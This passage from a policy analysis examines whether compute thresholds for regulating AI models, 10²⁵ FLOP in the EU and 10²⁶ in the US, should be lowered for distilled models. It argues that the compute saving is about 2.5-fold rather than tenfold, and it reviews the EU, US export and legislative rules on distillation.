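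The second proposal is to lower the threshold when a developer uses distillation or a similar technique. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that these techniques reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so the EU threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP and a US threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

### Is the saving really tenfold?

The tenfold figure for distillation is based in large part on how much smaller students are than their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and DistilBERT, which is 40 percent smaller. They also cite Orca, which used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which was distilled from a Llama 2 model with 50 times less compute. They reason that if a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, a developer can reach comparable abilities with about a tenth of the compute.

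By the rule of six, a model with a tenth as many parameters as another takes a tenth of the compute to train on the same text, whether or not it has a teacher. Comparing a student's training compute with its teacher's shows how much distillation saved only if the student is as good as the teacher, and small students usually aren't.

Some of their other evidence does measure compute saved, but in reinforcement learning rather than in pretraining a language model, which uses most of the compute that the thresholds count. One example is the kickstarting experiment that Barnett also cites, which reduced training steps roughly tenfold. With a related technique called reincarnation, the savings were 10- to 15-fold for matching an earlier agent and only 2- to 5-fold for surpassing it.

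Their own chart is the most relevant evidence. It uses data from *MiniLLM* to compare language models trained with and without a teacher, and it shows the best distilled models matching the others with 60 percent less compute. This means they needed 40 percent as much, which is a saving of

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times

This is close to Busbridge and colleagues' upper figure of three and consistent with Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving. It applies to the best distilled models, so a typical saving would be smaller.

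A 2.5-fold saving would put the EU threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. The table shows which models each threshold would cover, using the earlier rough estimates of pretraining compute. All five trained on text from other developers' models.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵ | Over 4 × 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
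| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, including its base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.8 × 10²³ | No | No | No |

A tenfold cut in the compute threshold would subject the Allen Institute to rules written for the most advanced models, even though the main pretraining run for its model used at most 1,024 chips.

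Pistillo and Villalobos say "up to" tenfold, and they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings. A cautious regulator might still prefer the upper figure, believing that missing a dangerous model is worse than examining a harmless one. EU law eases the burden of this approach by letting a developer contest the presumption if it can show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

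The number of developers affected is another concern. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴. They considered this manageable but warned that the number could grow because these techniques are relatively cheap. Erben and colleagues want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because they think 10²⁵ already catches too many models that are unlikely to pose systemic risk. For a distilled model, that is a hundred times the threshold Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

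Any lower threshold for distilled models also needs a definition of "distilled". If training on any amount of teacher text counted as distillation, the lower threshold would soon apply to nearly every new model that trains on web pages.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a strong student without estimating the compute it inherited from its teacher. However, regulators usually have to wait until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

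### The United States

Executive Order 14110, from 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the order did not address reusing models, and no known model had exceeded that threshold by December 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have covered some models derived from those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not students of teachers trained with less.

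The Biden administration's January 2025 framework for exports of AI chips and models would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted published weights, however much compute had gone into them. Requiring a license would have achieved little for files that anyone abroad could already download.

Under the exemption, a foreign developer could also have downloaded an American open-weight model, generated traces with it and trained a new model on them without a license for the teacher's weights. The control covered model weights but not the text a model generates.

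The government withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so the control on closed weights is gone too. The withdrawal changed little for students of open teachers, because the rule had not restricted those teachers. Reviving it with the same exemption would not restrict them either.

Congress's pending measures on distillation don't fill this gap with a compute count. The bill on adversarial distillation concerns unauthorized access, but using an open model doesn't require that. Section 1651 tests whether a model is "substantially" derived from a restricted one. Applying this test doesn't require deciding how many FLOP a student inherited, but it does require developers to know which models generated their training data.
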